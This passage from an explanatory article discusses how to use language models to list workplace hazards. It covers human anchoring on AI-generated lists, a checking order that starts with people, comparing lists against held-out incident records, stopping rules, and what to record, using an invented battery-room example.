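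These totals also probably don't measure knowledge. Clearer instructions and longer lists raised them, although changing the prompt doesn't change how many theorems a model knows. For Qwen2.5 7B, the estimated number of diseases was 763, the same number it had named, but it would probably recognise others. The estimates are better understood as how many items a model would eventually list if somebody kept repeating the same request. For hazards, an estimate that nothing remains could just mean that a different prompt is needed to find more.

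### Listing first or editing first

Someone still has to look for the missing hazards, because an estimate does not identify them. Most reviewers start from the model's list, which seems to narrow their search.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 professional developers to review small programs containing planted problems. For some programs, the developers started with a review by GPT-4, and for others they started from scratch. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. The developers reported a median of 50% whether or not they started with one of these reviews.

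If the developers had searched as well as they did alone, the combined result should have been better. It would have been about 71% if their misses were independent of GPT-4's, and about 61% if the misses had a correlation of 0.4, similar to that between different models' errors. The developers instead concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had flagged. They reported an average of 11.8 problems per review, 7.1 from GPT-4 and 4.7 of their own, whereas developers working alone reported 7.7. Some of the fall from 7.7 to 4.7 is harmless, since nobody needs to find a problem twice, but that does not explain why they found no more of the planted problems.

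The AI reviews did not save time or make the developers more confident. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that people finish their own review before seeing the automated one. The experiment used GPT-4, which is an old model, but a better list might make reviewers even less inclined to search elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites the experiment as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much. It also cites a study of 4,335 proposed code changes, in which developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close the changes.

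*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a writing experiment in which 60 people came up with ideas to support a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others first had to write at least three ideas of their own. Those who started alone produced more ideas, and their ideas overlapped less with GPT-4's. They also spent about a quarter longer on the task, which may partly explain why they produced more.

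AI can also help people find more defects. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), testers who used a language model found an average of 6.5 defects in a program with 38 known ones, while testers working manually found 3.7. Together, the testers with AI help found 33 of the defects, and the manual testers found 24. The result may differ from Tufano's because these testers wrote and ran tests, which can expose defects that nobody has listed, whereas Tufano's developers received a finished review. The problem may therefore be starting from a finished list rather than using AI.

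No experiment appears to have compared the two orders when safety engineers list hazards. Siddique instead built a mathematical model of four ways to divide the work, assuming that a person working alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI system finds 65%.

| Order of work | Hazards found in Siddique's model |
|---|---|
| AI lists hazards, then a person reviews the list | 68% |
| Three people and the AI list hazards separately, then merge | 88% |
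| People list hazards, and the AI only helps with paperwork | 84% |
| A person lists hazards, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The first order does badly because Siddique assumes that a reviewer who has seen the AI's list considers fewer possibilities, spends most of the time checking existing items and drops some of their own ideas that the AI did not mention. Siddique also assumes that managers cut review time by 40%. Under these assumptions, a reviewer who could find 85% of hazards alone finds only about 9% of those the AI missed.

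Siddique chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. The result depends heavily on the time cut, which the calculation applies only when the AI goes first. If managers cut the time in both cases, the last row falls from 90% to 67%, about the same as the first. Listing hazards before seeing the AI's list may therefore help only if people still get enough time.

The conclusion also depends on how good the AI system is. By Siddique's formula, reviewing the AI's list works as well as one unaided person only if the AI finds about 84% of hazards alone. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, which does not follow from its formula. A leading model might exceed either figure on a well-documented system, but hardly anyone has measured recall on hazards, so a team can't assume it does.

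*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI system that finds 70% will together find 94%. That figure comes from multiplying the two miss rates, 20% and 30%, which assumes that the misses are independent. If the misses had a correlation of 0.4, the pair would find about 87%. That is still better than either alone, but they would miss about 13% of hazards instead of 6%.

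On this evidence, at least one person who knows the site should write their own list before reading the model's. The model can then check that person's list for gaps, and a fresh run that hasn't been given the list can produce an independent one for comparison.

When someone has to start from the model's list, specific questions may help. The STPA tool that Tetteh and colleagues built prompts the model to stop after each part of the analysis and ask the engineer what to add, what to remove or change, and what needs more detail. It also prompts the model to name areas where it may have missed something. The engineer can start with those areas, though a model that left out emergencies entirely is unlikely to name them.

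### Comparing the list with incidents

Incident records can reveal hazards that neither people nor models thought of. To check a list's recall, a reviewer should start from each incident and look for a hazard on the list that covers it. Starting from the listed hazards and looking for similar incidents checks precision instead. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses this second approach. It presents a tool that writes hazard scenarios based on reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and tests whether the scenarios are realistic by comparing each one with the most similar report in a held-out set.

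The reviewer should check the list against incidents that were not in the prompt. If the model was given the incident reports, finding those incidents on its list shows only that it used the reports. The reviewer can give the model half of the records and keep the other half, preferably the later one, for checking.

Suppose the warehouse company has set aside 12 battery-room incidents, and the list covers nine of them. That is 75% coverage, but with so few incidents the true share could plausibly be from 47% to 91%. Even if the list covered all 12, it could still miss up to about 22% of such incidents. It would have to cover all of 59 incidents before the company could be 95% confident that it covers at least 95% of them. Few sites have that many relevant records, and a hazard that has never hurt anyone may not appear in any of them.

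### When to stop

A team should choose its stopping rule before it sees the results, so that it doesn't stop just because the latest result looks good. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) sets out ways to certify that a search has found most of the relevant items. Its guarantees hold only if the search method and the rules for checking it are fixed in advance. They also assume that whoever checks an item always judges it correctly. Nobody can promise that for hazards, so a team listing them can't get the same guarantee.

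Stopping after three runs that add nothing new is a weak rule, because a hazard with a 10% chance of appearing in each run has a 73% chance of being missing from all three. Three such runs are strong evidence only against missing hazards that the model would list at least 63% of the time.

More runs help, but they may still miss some items. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared AI product ideas with people's. As the number of AI ideas grew to 1,000, they covered more of the human ideas, but some areas remained consistently harder to reach.

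A better rule would require all of the following, though nobody has tested this combination:

1. Every row of the grid has either hazards or a reason why it has none.
2. Three more runs add no confirmed hazard. They use different wordings, and at least one uses a model from another developer.
3. A site walk and a set of unused incidents reveal no serious hazard that is missing from the list.

If a check reveals a hazard that fits no row, the team should add a row, ask the model about it separately and repeat the checks. If time runs out first, the team should record that the list is unfinished.

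### What to record before accepting the list

Two hazard lists can look identical even though one took a team several days and the other is a model's first answer with a few edits. Siddique suggests that an assessor should ask who worked in what order, whether the AI is known to be good enough for that order, and where each safety claim came from. The reviewer can answer these questions only if the team kept a record. The table shows an invented example of such a record for the battery room.

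| What to record | Battery-room entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Charging, maintenance and power cuts, but not battery deliveries |
| Model and prompts | Model version, date, settings and full text of each request |
| Order of work | One person walked around the site before seeing the model's list |
| Source of each hazard | 16 from the model, 8 of them also from the walk; 2 from the walk alone |
| Matching rule | Hazards match only if the same safeguard would deal with both |
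| Estimate from runs | At least 17.8, from five runs of one model |
| Estimate from the walk | 20 |
| Unused incidents | 9 of 12 covered |
| Rejected items | Lithium fire, because the batteries are lead-acid |
| Reasons to reopen the list | New chargers, a new layout or an incident the list does not cover |

The manager should not accept this list yet. The estimate from the runs suggests that only about two hazards are missing, but the walk found two that the model had never mentioned, both in the emergency group. The list also does not cover three incidents. The manager should next ask the model about emergencies separately. In the earlier invented test, this produced the ventilation alarm or the blocked exit in 94% of runs. The manager then needs a fresh check, such as a walk by somebody else, because the hazards from the first walk are now on the list.
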